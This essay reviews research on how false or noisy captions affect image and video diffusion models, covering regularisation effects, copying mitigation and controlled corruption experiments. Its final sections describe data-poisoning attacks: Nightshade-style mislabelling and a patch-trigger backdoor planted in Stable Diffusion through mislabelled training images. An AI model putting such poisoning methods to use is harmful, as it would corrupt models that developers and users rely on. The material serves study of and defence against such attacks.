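A change in guidance seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Random errors act like a slightly lower guidance scale, which can improve FID on its own. But reducing the scale usually lowers Inception Score somewhat, whereas here both measures improved, and Chen and colleagues found a better trade-off between them across the range of scales.

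Swapping captions at random can hardly teach a generator a wrong association, because it spreads the word "dog" over pictures of every kind. A generator that learns well despite random swaps may still learn a wrong association from a captioner that mentions a dog whenever a picture contains a leash.

Two variants of the experiment came slightly closer to captions that mention things not in the picture. In one, Chen and colleagues confined the label errors to ImageNet classes that also appear in CIFAR-100, but still chose each wrong label at random from that group. In the other, they asked GPT-4 to rewrite CC3M captions so that they no longer fully matched the pictures. The instructions defined five levels of corruption, and the program picked a level at random for each caption. They chose this variant because real captions are more likely to contain a wrong object or a partly wrong sentence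 than to belong to another picture. Slight corruption also helped in this variant.

The GPT-4 result is the most relevant one for false mentions, but it is hard to interpret. A language model asked to falsify captions may make some substitutions repeatedly, such as "cat" for "dog". Some pictures captioned "cat" would then show dogs, and this error would be systematic. Testing whether the generator learned it would require prompting the generator with "cat" and counting the dogs, because the average CLIP score would barely change.

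### Why wrong labels might help

A plausible explanation is that the errors act as regularisation, which is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of disturbing the labels of the ImageNet model:

| Change to training | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.44 | 138.5 |
| Wrong labels, fixed before training | 8.44 | 140.3 |
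| Wrong labels, chosen afresh during training | 8.13 | 143.1 |
| Dropout | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Label smoothing | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Uniform noise in the label's embedding, fixed | 7.94 | 154.5 |
| Uniform noise in the label's embedding, fresh | 7.00 | 170.7 |
| Gaussian noise in the label's embedding, fresh | 6.91 | 180.8 |

Dropout randomly blanks out part of the label's embedding, its numerical form, and label smoothing blends a little of the other classes into each label. Both are standard regularisers, and they gave roughly the same FID as fixed wrong labels and a better Inception Score. Any mild blurring of the label helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the labels being false. Noise that changed during training helped more than noise the network could memorise.

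The amount of training supports this reading. With 64 pictures per step on each of eight processors, and 178,000 steps, the ImageNet model was trained on every picture about 70 times, and a similar calculation for CC3M gives about the same number. That much repetition makes overfitting a real danger. If a developer trains on billions of pictures and uses each one only a few times, wrong captions have much less overfitting to prevent, and I would not expect the benefit to be as large.

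### The theory

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which points in $d$ dimensions stand in for pictures. Each class $k$ is a bell-shaped cluster, and the network is linear: it predicts the noise as $Wz_t+Vc$, where $c$ is the embedding of the label and $W$ and $V$ are matrices that the network learns separately for each class. In place of wrong labels, training adds Gaussian noise to the embedding, turning $c$ into $c+\gamma\xi$, where $\gamma$ sets the amount. The analysis leaves out guidance. It proceeds as follows:

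1. Averaging the squared error over the added noise gives the ordinary loss plus $\gamma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Statisticians call such a term a ridge penalty.
2. The penalty makes it costly to rely on the label, so the best $V$ shrinks. The network compensates through $W$, as though the cluster were wider than it is.
3. A sampler that follows the resulting score produces, for class $k$, the distribution

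$$\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_k}{1+\gamma^2},\;\Sigma_k+\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\lVert\hat\mu_k\rVert^2 I\right)$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the training examples in the class. The sampler would reproduce both exactly if the labels were clean. In one dimension, with a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and an exaggerated $\gamma$ of 0.5, the mean shrinks to 1.6 and the variance grows to 1.8.

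The first theorem is that the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, rises by an amount of order $\gamma^2 d$. The second is that the output gets closer to the true distribution. The squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, falls by at least the order of $\gamma^2 d/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples in the class. This second theorem requires $\gamma$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ for the largest class.

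The factor $d$ in the entropy theorem appears to come from an algebra mistake. Setting the derivatives of the stated loss to zero gives $\hat\mu_k\hat\mu_k^{\top}$ where the paper has $\lVert\hat\mu_k\rVert^2 I$. The two terms are equal in one dimension, but in higher dimensions the corrected term widens the cluster only along the line from the origin to its centre, instead of in every direction. For a class with a covariance close to the identity, the entropy gain is then of order $\gamma^2$, regardless of the number of dimensions. The theorem about quality depends largely on the shrunken mean and seems to hold after the correction.

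If the data are centred on the origin, shrinking a class mean towards the origin moves it towards the average of the whole dataset. The theory is therefore a simple model of weakened conditioning. Slight weakening helps in this model because a mean estimated from limited examples is a little wrong, and shrinking it slightly lowers the expected error. The guaranteed gain gets smaller as $n_k$ grows, which again suggests that large datasets would benefit less.

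However, the shift in the class mean seems too small to explain why FID fell by more than 10%. Chen and colleagues put the noise level suggested by the theory at about 0.03, and at that level the class mean moves by less than 0.1%.

### Does the theory cover a wrong word?

Small Gaussian noise barely moves the embedding of "dog", and the disturbances average out over many training steps. A false caption instead replaces one meaning with another, and if it stays the same throughout training, the error is in the same direction each time.

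The theory offers a rough analogy for random caption errors but does not cover systematic ones. Suppose that, in the theory's setting, 5 percent of the pictures labelled "dog" show something else. These pictures pull the mean of the class towards themselves. If they are drawn at random from the whole dataset, the mean moves 5 percent of the way to the dataset's average, the same direction in which Gaussian noise moves it. If they all show empty leashes, the mean moves towards leashes. Gaussian noise cannot reproduce that shift because it favours no direction.

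It also cannot show whether a network would start to distrust text in general. Each class has its own $W$ and $V$, so errors in one class never affect another. Most captions in a real dataset are nearly unique, so a class with hundreds of examples has no obvious counterpart there.

### Noise in the embedding as a training method

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called condition embedding perturbation, which doesn't require the developer to falsify any captions. At every training step, the program adds fresh uniform or Gaussian noise to the embedding of the caption or label. It scales the noise by $\gamma/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the embedding and $\gamma$ was 1 in the main experiments.

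The method produced the best results in the table above. With uniform noise, it also lowered the FID of the transformer-based ImageNet model from 6.76 to 5.51, and that of the CC3M model from 19.85 to 17.93. The CC3M model's Inception Score rose only from 30.1 to 30.8. Its image precision rose from 0.61 to 0.65, while its image recall fell from 0.42 to 0.41 (0.39 with Gaussian noise). The pictures from this model, which was trained on real captions, therefore became more realistic but no more varied as measured by recall, although the entropy theorem predicts greater variety.

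Later work on video suggests that the benefit is not universal. *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* (Maduabuchi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes three of the same researchers, reports that plain Gaussian and uniform noise fail in video models because they disturb the consistency between frames. The team instead scaled the noise by how far each caption's embedding lay from the average of its training batch. On MSR-VTT, a set of captioned videos, this gave an FVD (the video counterpart of FID; lower is better) of 396, compared with 445 for Gaussian and 527 for uniform noise. Like FID, FVD is calculated without the prompt, so these figures don't show how well the models follow text.

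### Random captions as a remedy for copying

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, used false captions to stop generators from reproducing their training pictures. They froze Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder and autoencoder and trained only its denoising network for another 100,000 steps on 10,000 web pictures, going through each picture about 160 times. Each time a picture came up, the program had a 40 percent chance of replacing its caption with a random string of words.

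To measure copying, the researchers compared each generated picture with its closest match in the training set and took the 95th percentile of the similarity scores. For a single picture, a score above 0.5 suggests a partial copy. The table shows each measure without and with random captions.

| Training set | Similarity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added duplicates | 0.638 → 0.565 | 18.72 → 15.98 | 30.52 → 30.64 |
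| Duplicated pictures with varied captions | 0.576 → 0.586 | 18.44 → 15.92 | 30.27 → 30.54 |
| Duplicated pictures with the same captions | 0.663 → 0.580 | 16.94 → 15.63 | 30.62 → 30.57 |

Copying decreased in two of the three cases, and FID improved in all three. Giving each picture about twenty different captions from a captioning model worked better, lowering similarity from 0.638 to 0.420 in the set without added duplicates. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) continued this line of work by proposing more general captions, and *FPAN* (2025) did so by adding noise to the embeddings of individual tokens.

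The most relevant result is that the CLIP score hardly changed even though 40 percent of the captions were nonsense. But this was a mild test, because the generator could already follow text and every picture still appeared with its true caption most of the time. A random string of words also looks nothing like a normal caption, so the network could learn to treat it as a blank one, which would make the procedure equivalent to ordinary caption dropping at a higher rate. The network couldn't identify a fluent caption from another picture this way, because its wording looks normal.

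Somepalli and colleagues also tried occasionally replacing or inserting single random words in captions, which is closer to a false mention. The CLIP score again didn't fall (without added duplicates, it rose from 30.52 to 30.74), but the similarity score didn't fall either. Adding Gaussian noise to the caption embeddings reduced copying but worsened FID from 18.72 to 20.63, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found with their own noise settings.

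In a more extreme experiment, the researchers gave every picture in a ten-class subset of ImageNet its own permanent caption of six random tokens. The resulting model had an FID of 39.8, close to the 40.6 of a model whose pictures all had the caption "An image". A model trained on a captioning model's descriptions had an FID of 17.7. By that measure, random text was about as useful as no text. Yet the model with random captions copied more training pictures than the one with the single shared caption, and the copying increased markedly when the researchers also trained the text encoder. The model had begun to associate meaningless captions with particular pictures. Random errors can therefore create wrong associations after all, one picture at a time, if training repeats the same false pair often enough.

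## Experiments with captions that are partly false

A swapped caption is wrong about nearly everything in its picture, but a captioning model usually gets only a few details wrong, such as adding a dog to the leash on the hook or calling a black leash brown. Cheng and colleagues, using photographs, and Zheng and colleagues, using their videos of moving letters, imitated these mistakes by falsifying some details in captions and leaving the rest true. In both experiments, the false details made the generators worse at following prompts. In the experiment with letter videos, just a few false details made them much worse.

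### Photographs with altered sentences

Cheng and colleagues started with 8,012 photographs and descriptions written by people. Each photograph had a caption for the whole scene and descriptions of particular regions, such as a truck or the sky. The researchers used the language model LLaMA 2 to shorten each text to at most 77 tokens and to write an altered version by changing the content or structure, or by reshuffling the words into a new sentence.

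The researchers could then vary recall and precision separately. To raise recall, they added up to three region descriptions to the main caption, which increased the average number of nouns from 12.3 to 35.2. To lower precision, they replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the sentences with altered ones. They fine-tuned PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion model, on each of the 20 resulting training sets for ten passes through the photographs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the average score over five categories of T2I-CompBench (higher is better).

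| Unaltered sentences | No description added | One added | Two added | Three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2377 | 0.2701 | 0.2814 | 0.3000 |
| 25% | 0.2565 | 0.2834 | 0.2927 | 0.3138 |
| 50% | 0.2826 | 0.3137 | 0.3167 | 0.3237 |
| 75% | 0.2987 | 0.3251 | 0.3281 | 0.3361 |
| 100% | 0.3196 | 0.3379 | 0.3408 | 0.3471 |

The average rose with every increase in precision or recall. Surprisingly, additional text raised the score most when all of it was altered, from 0.2377 to 0.3000. When all of it was true, the gain was less than half as large.

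The altered sentences are typically mostly accurate, with a few wrong elements, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and this probably explains much of the result. Their one printed example is a photograph of a white double-decker bus and a truck at a city intersection. The altered main caption makes the bus black, moves the scene to a roundabout in the countryside, and adds a fountain, benches and flower beds. The altered region descriptions are much closer to the truth. They mention a white bus and a white truck with a red logo, although they change a number on the bus from 17 to 19 and put a party with streamers and balloons on board. Adding these descriptions raises the share of true details and corrects the colour of the bus. If this is common in the dataset, the improvement in the top row comes partly from higher precision.

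A reshuffled sentence may be false without mentioning anything absent from the picture. If "a dog on a bench" becomes "a bench on a dog", both objects are still in the picture and only the relation is wrong. The experiment therefore covers partly false captions in general, not only those that name absent objects.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall, because true main captions on their own scored higher (0.3196) than entirely altered captions with three added descriptions (0.3000), despite having about a third as many nouns. But another comparison in the same table favours recall, since captions with half their sentences altered and three descriptions added scored 0.3237, slightly more than the true main captions alone. The table can't show which matters more in general, because it's unclear how many added descriptions should count as equal to one corrected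 sentence.

The table also has no score for PixArt-α before fine-tuning. Using partly false descriptions gave better results than using fewer descriptions, but all 20 models may still be worse than the original. The best of them scored only 0.37 on colour, while versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that the same researchers fine-tuned on machine-written captions scored about 0.50 to 0.54. This only suggests that fine-tuning made PixArt-α worse, because the Stable Diffusion models had a different starting point and many more training pictures.

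Some scores fell much more than others. With no added descriptions, altering all the captions cut the colour score by nearly half, from 0.3437 to 0.1842. The score for interactions between objects, which comes from CLIP, fell only from 0.3086 to 0.2954. The two categories use different prompts, so part of this gap may reflect a real difference in how much the two skills declined. But CLIP scores also tend to vary within a narrow range, and a small change in them can accompany a large loss on other measures.

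None of these scores records what a faulty picture showed in place of the requested content, so they can't separate wrong association from weakened conditioning. The breadth of the damage is weak evidence for a general loss of influence for colour words. A set of 8,012 photographs can contain only a small part of the combinations of objects and colours in the benchmark, so if fine-tuning had merely taught the model a few wrong pairs, such as "roundabout" with pictures of intersections, most of the prompts should have been unaffected. However, colour words appear in so many captions that many separate wrong pairs could add up to the same loss. The paper also gives no guidance scale, and guidance could have hidden some of the effect of random errors.

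### Letters with false attributes

Zheng and colleagues avoided most of these uncertainties by generating both the videos and the captions. Their program draws one to three letters on a black background and moves them for about two seconds. It randomly chooses each letter and its font, colour, size, rotation, direction and speed. The caption states all of these, along with the start and end positions and any bounces off the edges. For example, one caption describes a medium-sized light green lowercase x in a handwritten font, rotated by 315 degrees, that starts at (0.29, 0.19) and moves at 291.4 degrees.

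The researchers trained 35 text-to-video models from scratch. Each had 800 million parameters and made 200 passes through the same 50,000 videos. The models differed only in their training captions, which combined seven levels of precision with five levels of recall. At a precision of 0.7, every stated attribute had a 30 percent chance of receiving a random wrong value. At a recall of 0.7, every attribute had a 30 percent chance of being left out of the caption. Each model then generated videos for new captions that were complete and true. The main results use no guidance.

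When the captions omitted nothing, the PSNR over the letters was 12.3 decibels for true captions and 12.4 at a precision of 0.99. At 0.95 it fell by 5.8 decibels to 6.6, which means the squared error was almost four times as large. Most of the drop had therefore occurred by the time one attribute in twenty was false, and lowering precision to 0.3 reduced the PSNR only a little further, to 4.3.

Colour accuracy, the share of letters with the requested colour, fell from 0.95 at full precision to 0.21 at a precision of 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.3. When the researchers tested the measuring program on their original videos, it identified between 95.6 and 99.5 percent of the colours correctly, depending on the number of letters.

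The design also allows a fairer comparison of false and missing details than the photographs do. A caption that states every attribute but gets half of them wrong contains as many true values as one that omits half and gets the rest right. Colour accuracy was 0.21 for the model trained on half-false captions and 0.39 for the model trained on half-complete ones. Their PSNRs were close, at 5.0 and 5.4 decibels. Zheng and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair of levels in their grid and found that, on average, precision mattered more than recall for colour, size, direction and speed, though the individual pairs varied a lot for direction and speed.

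Precision should have some advantage, because a wrong word removes more information from captions than a missing one. The attribute table lists ten equally common colours, so a reliable colour word carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits of information. If half the captions leave the colour out, the average is 1.66 bits. If half name a wrong colour, the average is only 0.74 bits, because nothing in a caption shows whether its colour is wrong, whereas a missing colour word shows that the colour has to come from elsewhere.

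### Colour accuracy compared with the ideal

The mixture formula gives an exact prediction for colour. Let $\alpha$ be the precision, and take a caption that says "red". An ideal network draws from

$$p(x\mid\text{red},r)=\alpha\,p_{\text{red}}(x\mid r)+\frac{1-\alpha}{9}\sum_{c\neq\text{red}}p_c(x\mid r)$$

where $r$ is the rest of the caption and $p_c$ is the distribution of videos in which the letter really has colour $c$. The sum runs over the nine other colours, which are equally likely because the program picks false values at random. The letter is therefore red with probability $\alpha$. If captions only omit colours and never falsify them, the formula has no false part, and the ideal network always draws the stated colour.

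| Training captions | Information in the colour word | Ideal colour accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true and complete | 3.32 bits | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Precision 0.5, nothing omitted | 0.74 bits | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Precision 0.3, nothing omitted | 0.22 bits | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Nothing false, recall 0.5 | 1.66 bits | 1.0 | 0.39 |

The models trained on false values fall far short of the ideal. At a precision of 0.3, the word "red" still makes red the most likely colour, since 30 percent of the letters with that word are red and fewer than 8 percent are any other particular colour. Yet the model drew the requested colour no more often than if it had ignored the word. We would expect this if false captions weaken the conditioning more than the mixture of true and false captions alone would. The colour word predicts so little that learning to use it may barely improve the network's predictions.

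Repetition may have made this worse. Each video came up 200 times in training, and nearly every caption is unique because it contains exact coordinates. A network could learn to recognise a training video from its coordinates and recall the colour. That would lower the training loss more than relying on an unreliable colour word, but it wouldn't help with a new caption.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution, however. That model never saw a false caption, yet its colour accuracy was only about 40 percent of the ideal, roughly the same as the accuracy measured at a precision of 0.5. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that false values at this level did roughly the damage the mixture predicts, on top of a loss that also occurs when captions are incomplete but not false.

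One possible cause is that the test captions differ from the training captions, since a model trained at a recall of 0.5 was given almost no captions that state everything. Another possible cause is measurement error in videos with several letters. The program reads each letter's colour from the pixels where that letter appears in the true video. If the model draws a red letter in the wrong place, the program finds either nothing or part of another letter at those pixels, and may count a correct colour as wrong.

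Misplaced letters have probably lowered at least some of the scores. A model that ignored colour words would match the requested colour about 10 percent of the time, whichever colours it preferred, because the test uses all ten colours equally often. The score of 0.08 is slightly lower, which suggests that the program found no readable letter in some of the places it checked.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how large this effect could be. Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on one-letter videos with true captions. On new one-letter videos, it drew the right colour 98 percent of the time. On three-letter videos, its colour accuracy was 0.165 and its PSNR was 4.1 decibels, presumably because it failed to draw or place all the letters. It scored lower than the model trained on half-false captions, even though it had learned its colour words almost perfectly.

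Some evidence suggests that the letters stayed closer to their places in the models trained on corrupted captions. At a precision and recall of 0.7, the direction score was still 0.94. In videos with several letters, the program measures direction inside a region that follows the true path, so a high score requires something in the region, but almost anything there will seem to move the right way. The model trained only on single letters had a direction score of 0.357 on three-letter videos. It therefore seems unlikely that many regions were empty at moderate levels of corruption, although this doesn't show what happened at a precision of 0.5 or 0.3.

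Colour results for one-letter videos would settle the question, because the program finds a single letter wherever it is. The paper's appendix breaks down PSNR, size, direction and speed by the number of letters, but not colour. PSNR falls in one-letter videos too, from 11.7 decibels with true captions to 7.2 at a precision of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.3. False captions therefore damage more than the ability to keep several letters apart. But a misplaced letter also lowers PSNR, so we can't tell from these figures whether the colour was right.

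### The steep drop between 99 and 95 percent

The information in the captions decreases gradually as precision falls. A colour word still carries 97 percent of its original information at a precision of 0.99 and 87 percent at 0.95, so the sudden loss of PSNR between these levels needs another explanation.

Errors in separate attributes add up, which explains part of the loss. With seven attributes per letter, a precision of 0.95 leaves $0.95^7$, or about 70 percent, of the letters with a fully correct description. An ideal network would draw the other 30 percent or so with at least one fault. Suppose, very pessimistically, that each faulty letter has as much error as the average letter from the model trained at a precision of 0.3. The PSNR would then be about 10 decibels if we average the decibels, or 8.2 if we average the squared errors first. Counting the start and end positions as two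 more attributes lowers the second figure to 7.6. The measured value of 6.6 is below all of these estimates, so this mix of correct and faulty letters cannot account for the whole loss.

Quality also drops when captions omit attributes, even if they omit only a tenth of them. According to Zheng and colleagues, quality stayed high only when precision was at least 0.99 and nothing was omitted, which was true of just two of the 35 models. The network seems to learn to place and draw letters precisely only when nearly all its captions are both correct and complete, and otherwise does so much more roughly. The paper doesn't test this idea, but tracking position errors during training would be a good way to do so.

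Each point in the grid comes from a single training run, so the exact location of the drop is uncertain, and the true threshold could easily be at 0.97 or 0.93. Runs with perfect captions also varied unexpectedly. For example, a model trained mostly on eight-second videos had a PSNR of only 6.6 decibels on two-second ones, although a sixth of its training videos were that short. But a single bad run can't explain the whole pattern, since the models at lower precision are all poor as well.

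### Slower training

Corrupted captions also slowed training. Zheng and colleagues measured how much computation each model needed to reach a fixed loss on new videos with true captions. The model trained on true captions reached that loss after about a quarter of its 200 passes. When the captions omitted nothing but included false values, models needed up to 3.3 times as much computation. At a recall of 0.3, every model needed at least twice as much, and the one whose precision was also 0.3 never reached the target loss.

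By this measure, missing details did harm more consistently than false ones, although false ones did more damage to colour. The effect of false values was also irregular. At a recall of 0.9, the measure was 1.41 times the baseline when captions contained no false values, 3.62 times at a precision of 0.5, but only 2.35 times at 0.3. Differences between single runs probably explain at least part of this irregularity.

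The loss is a poor guide to prompt adherence. The model with a precision of 0.3 and nothing omitted reached the target loss but drew the requested colour only 8 percent of the time. Most of each frame is black background, which a network can presumably predict well without using the colour word. A developer who watched only the loss would see that the model trained slowly but might miss that it had failed to learn its colours.

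### Attributes that captions never mention

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed one attribute from every caption and left the others complete and true. An ideal network would reproduce the attribute's distribution in the training videos. If a third of the training letters are large and the captions never mention size, a third of the generated letters should be large.

The researchers trained four models for each missing attribute, each from different random weights, and used the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the output departed from the training distribution. Direction stayed close to that distribution, averaging 0.006, because the start and end positions in the caption largely determine it. Size averaged 0.029, which for three equally common sizes corresponds to drawing one of them about 45 percent of the time instead of 33. Colour averaged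 0.099, and each model preferred different colours.

In a more tightly controlled version with a single attribute, the average for size rose to 0.44, which corresponds to drawing one size almost 80 percent of the time. Models trained without any text had an average of 0.03. The difference was much smaller for colour, where the averages were 0.10 with text and 0.06 without.

These defaults make wrong associations harder to identify. If a generator keeps drawing large letters when the prompt asks for small ones, it may have learned to associate the word "small" with large letters. Alternatively, the word may no longer affect its output, and the generator may draw large letters by default, because chance can strongly bias a default. Training several models from different starting weights would help distinguish these explanations. A wrong association should recur in all of them because it comes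 from the captions, whereas an arbitrary default should change from one model to the next.

The experiment also comes close to testing whether damage spreads from one word to others. It changes the captions for only one attribute, but it omits that attribute instead of falsifying it, and the researchers report only how the missing attribute came out. In their main grid, every attribute is equally likely to be false, and Cheng and colleagues let a language model choose what to change in their altered sentences. Neither study can therefore show whether false colours would make a network follow correctly stated sizes or fonts less closely. The letter videos would be ideal for this test, since the program could falsify only the colours and then measure everything else.

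### Why slight corruption helped in one study and hurt in another

Chen and colleagues found that their generators improved when up to 7.5 percent of the captions belonged to other pictures. In the letter videos, a 5 percent share of false attributes roughly halved the PSNR in decibels. Both results can be right despite the apparent contradiction, because the studies differ in many ways.

One difference between the experiments is whether they corrupt whole captions or single attributes. Chen and colleagues corrupted 5 percent of the captions and left the rest unchanged. In the letter videos, each attribute has a 5 percent chance of being false, and a caption for three letters has 21 attributes. With equal numbers of one-, two- and three-letter videos, about 49 percent of the captions contain at least one false attribute. At a precision of 0.99, the share is about 13 percent, and the PSNR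 didn't fall. The letter models therefore tolerated a larger share of false captions than the 7.5 percent at which the other generators still improved, but a much smaller share of false statements.

The tasks also differ. A label such as "golden retriever" leaves the pose, background and lighting open. If slightly wrong labels make a network's classes less sharply defined, its pictures can become more varied and still be good pictures of golden retrievers. A caption in the letter videos specifies almost everything, including the letter's starting position to a hundredth of the frame's width, so any additional variety is an error.

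The choice of measure makes this difference larger. FID and the Inception Score don't take the prompt into account, while PSNR penalises every departure from it. A letter of the right shape and colour in slightly the wrong place can lower PSNR as much as a missing letter. Guidance probably hid some errors in the tests by Chen and colleagues as well.

They did report a higher CLIP score for slightly corrupted captions, but the results with photographs suggest that this is weak evidence that prompt adherence improved too. When Cheng and colleagues altered a quarter of the sentences in their longest captions, the CLIP-based score changed only from 0.3100 to 0.3095, while the colour score fell from 0.3717 to 0.3581 and the texture score from 0.4662 to 0.4503. A CLIP score can therefore stay almost the same while a generator gets worse at drawing the details it is asked for.

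That comparison may even be an example of slight corruption doing harm in photographs. If a quarter of the details in an altered sentence are wrong, which is only a guess, altering a quarter of the sentences makes about 6 percent of all details false. At that level, the average score fell from 0.3471 to 0.3361. Chen and colleagues report an improvement in the closest counterpart, an experiment in which GPT-4 rewrote captions to make them partly wrong. The main difference is again the measure, since a benchmark that checks colours and textures one by one can detect errors that FID cannot. But the photograph experiment also involved fine-tuning an existing model, which had already learned from far more data and may have had less to gain from regularisation.

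The amount of data doesn't explain the conflicting results. If slight corruption helps as regularisation, the letter-video models should have benefited the most, because they had far fewer training examples than the ImageNet models and trained on each one more often. Yet their best result was a gain of 0.1 decibels at a precision of 0.99, which is too small to be meaningful in a single run. Either the benefit doesn't carry over to tasks in which the caption determines nearly everything, or PSNR can't detect it.

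The effect that Chen and colleagues report is unlikely to be due to chance, even though they don't report repeated runs at each level of corruption. Across many training runs, they found the same pattern with two datasets, several types of generator and different kinds of corruption, and it persisted after they trained the models further to follow outlines and segmentation maps. However, repeating an experiment with the same measures can't correct for what those measures miss. The evidence for harm comes from only two independent experiments, but both tested directly whether the output matched the prompt.

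Most likely, a few wrong captions can make pictures more realistic and varied but make the generator slightly worse at following precise instructions. Swapping whole captions for 5 percent of the letter videos would test how much of the disagreement comes from whether errors are confined to a few captions or spread over many. An ideal network would then lose less than half a decibel. If a real one stayed near 12 decibels, the steep drop would come from spreading the errors over so many captions. If it fell to around 7, the task and the measure would better explain the drop.

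## Experiments that pair a word with the same wrong content every time

Data-poisoning experiments show what a generator learns when a word repeatedly appears with the same wrong content. In these experiments, security researchers study attacks by deliberately adding mislabelled examples to a training set and checking whether the finished model misbehaves. Random errors, by contrast, give the generator no particular wrong content to associate with a word.

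The best-known method is Nightshade, from the University of Chicago. Its developers first tried plain mislabelling, the technique closest to an ordinary false caption. Between 500 and 1,000 mislabelled pictures were enough to corrupt what a generator drew for a word such as "dog", although a web dataset contains millions of pictures. The developers attribute this to how few pictures even a large dataset such as LAION-Aesthetic contains for any one concept, including pictures captioned with related terms. The number of false captions therefore matters less than the number of true captions for the same concept.

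*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) used Nightshade as a baseline for fine-tuning two newer generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each of its six tests linked a prompt word to some extra content, such as "fruit" to strawberries or "CEO" to baldness. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the extra content appeared from 2–27 percent to 44–91 percent on SDXL, and from 0–9 percent to 52–94 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the effect is not limited to older models. However, these tests mostly show a word's meaning becoming narrower, since a strawberry is a fruit, whereas a false mention would replace that meaning. Researchers who study attacks also have little reason to publish failed attempts, so the published rates may overstate how easily the effect occurs.

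### False captions and wrong pictures

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) give enough detail to compare how often a word's captions were false with how often the word later produced wrong pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small sets of photographs. ImageNette has ten very different classes, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, and Caltech15 has fifteen classes of 200 pictures each. Every caption followed the pattern "A photo of a church".

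In each set the researchers chose one target word, "garbage truck" for ImageNette and "binoculars" for Caltech15. They gave its caption to a random 5 or 10 percent of the pictures from the other classes and added the same visual mark, the patch, to each of them. The pictures that really showed garbage trucks or binoculars had no patch. The falsely captioned pictures therefore showed many different objects and had only the patch in common.

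The researchers trained the generator for 50 passes through the pictures, keeping its text encoder frozen. They then prompted it with the target caption, using a guidance weight of 5, and had separate classifiers sort 1,000 outputs by object and patch. The second column of the table comes from a formula in the paper, assuming that the ImageNette classes are equal in size.

| Training set | False share of the word's captions | Wrong object, with patch | Right object, with patch |
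|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

An ideal network without guidance would draw the wrong object as often as the captions were false. The real network exceeded that rate by 3 to 12 percentage points. This is much closer to the ideal than the result for the letter videos, where a model trained with 50 percent false colours drew the right colour only 21 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues also found that longer training did not strengthen the effect, as we would expect if the network had already settled near the proportions in its captions. Stable Diffusion had presumably learned what a garbage truck looks like before this experiment, but the false captions still taught it to draw the wrong object.

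A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to consistently replacing one object with another. The training set contained 500 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, and some of the cats had a patch and the caption "A photo of a dog". At a mislabelling rate of 10 percent, 8.4 percent of the outputs were wrong, and at 50 percent, 53.2 percent were. It's unclear whether the mislabelling rates refer to all the pictures or only to the cats. The false share of the "dog" captions at the two rates would be 17 and 50 percent if they refer to all the pictures, or 9 and 33 percent if they refer only to the cats, so the outputs again roughly match the captions.

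The share of wrong objects rose slightly, by 0.5 to 4 points, when the falsely captioned pictures had duplicates in the training set.

### The role of guidance

The patched pictures resemble the pictures of empty leashes in the earlier calculation, because every one has the target word in its caption. The simplified guidance rule predicts that stronger guidance will not remove such pictures. Pan and colleagues found that a high guidance weight produced even more patches, especially at the higher rate of mislabelling, although the weight mattered less than the number of false captions.

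The researchers also ran a control experiment without the patch, in which the false captions belonged to ordinary pictures from the other classes. The simplified rule fails in this random case. Only a tenth of the non-truck pictures had the caption "garbage truck", compared with all of the trucks. At a guidance scale of 5, the rule predicts about one wrong object in 10,000 outputs, but the researchers found wrong objects among their 1,000 outputs. They give the rates only in a chart.

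Memorisation could explain this, since training went through each small set of pictures 50 times. Another possibility is that the network's blank-prompt prediction still reflected Stable Diffusion's original training data. Golf balls are rare on the web, so compared with that data they would look almost as characteristic of the prompt "garbage truck" as garbage trucks do, and guidance would do little to remove them. In either case, a developer who fine-tunes on a few thousand pictures can't rely on guidance to correct for random caption errors.

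### Shared details spread further than wrong objects

No training picture shows a garbage truck with a patch, so an ideal network given the prompt "garbage truck" would draw either a clean truck or some other object with a patch. But the real network put the patch on the correct object in 16 to 38 percent of its outputs. On ImageNette at the higher rate, 73 percent of all outputs had the patch, compared with 47 percent of the training pictures captioned "garbage truck".

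The network had apparently learned the patch as a separate detail that goes with the word. Real generators can combine parts they have never seen together, such as an unfamiliar object and a familiar colour, so they can also add a wrong detail to an object they otherwise draw correctly.

At lower rates of mislabelling, most of the patched outputs showed the correct object. This was the case when Pan and colleagues mislabelled 1 percent of the pictures from other classes, which made about 8 percent of the "garbage truck" captions false. Wrong objects outnumbered correct ones in the patched outputs only when the mislabelling rate reached about 5 percent.

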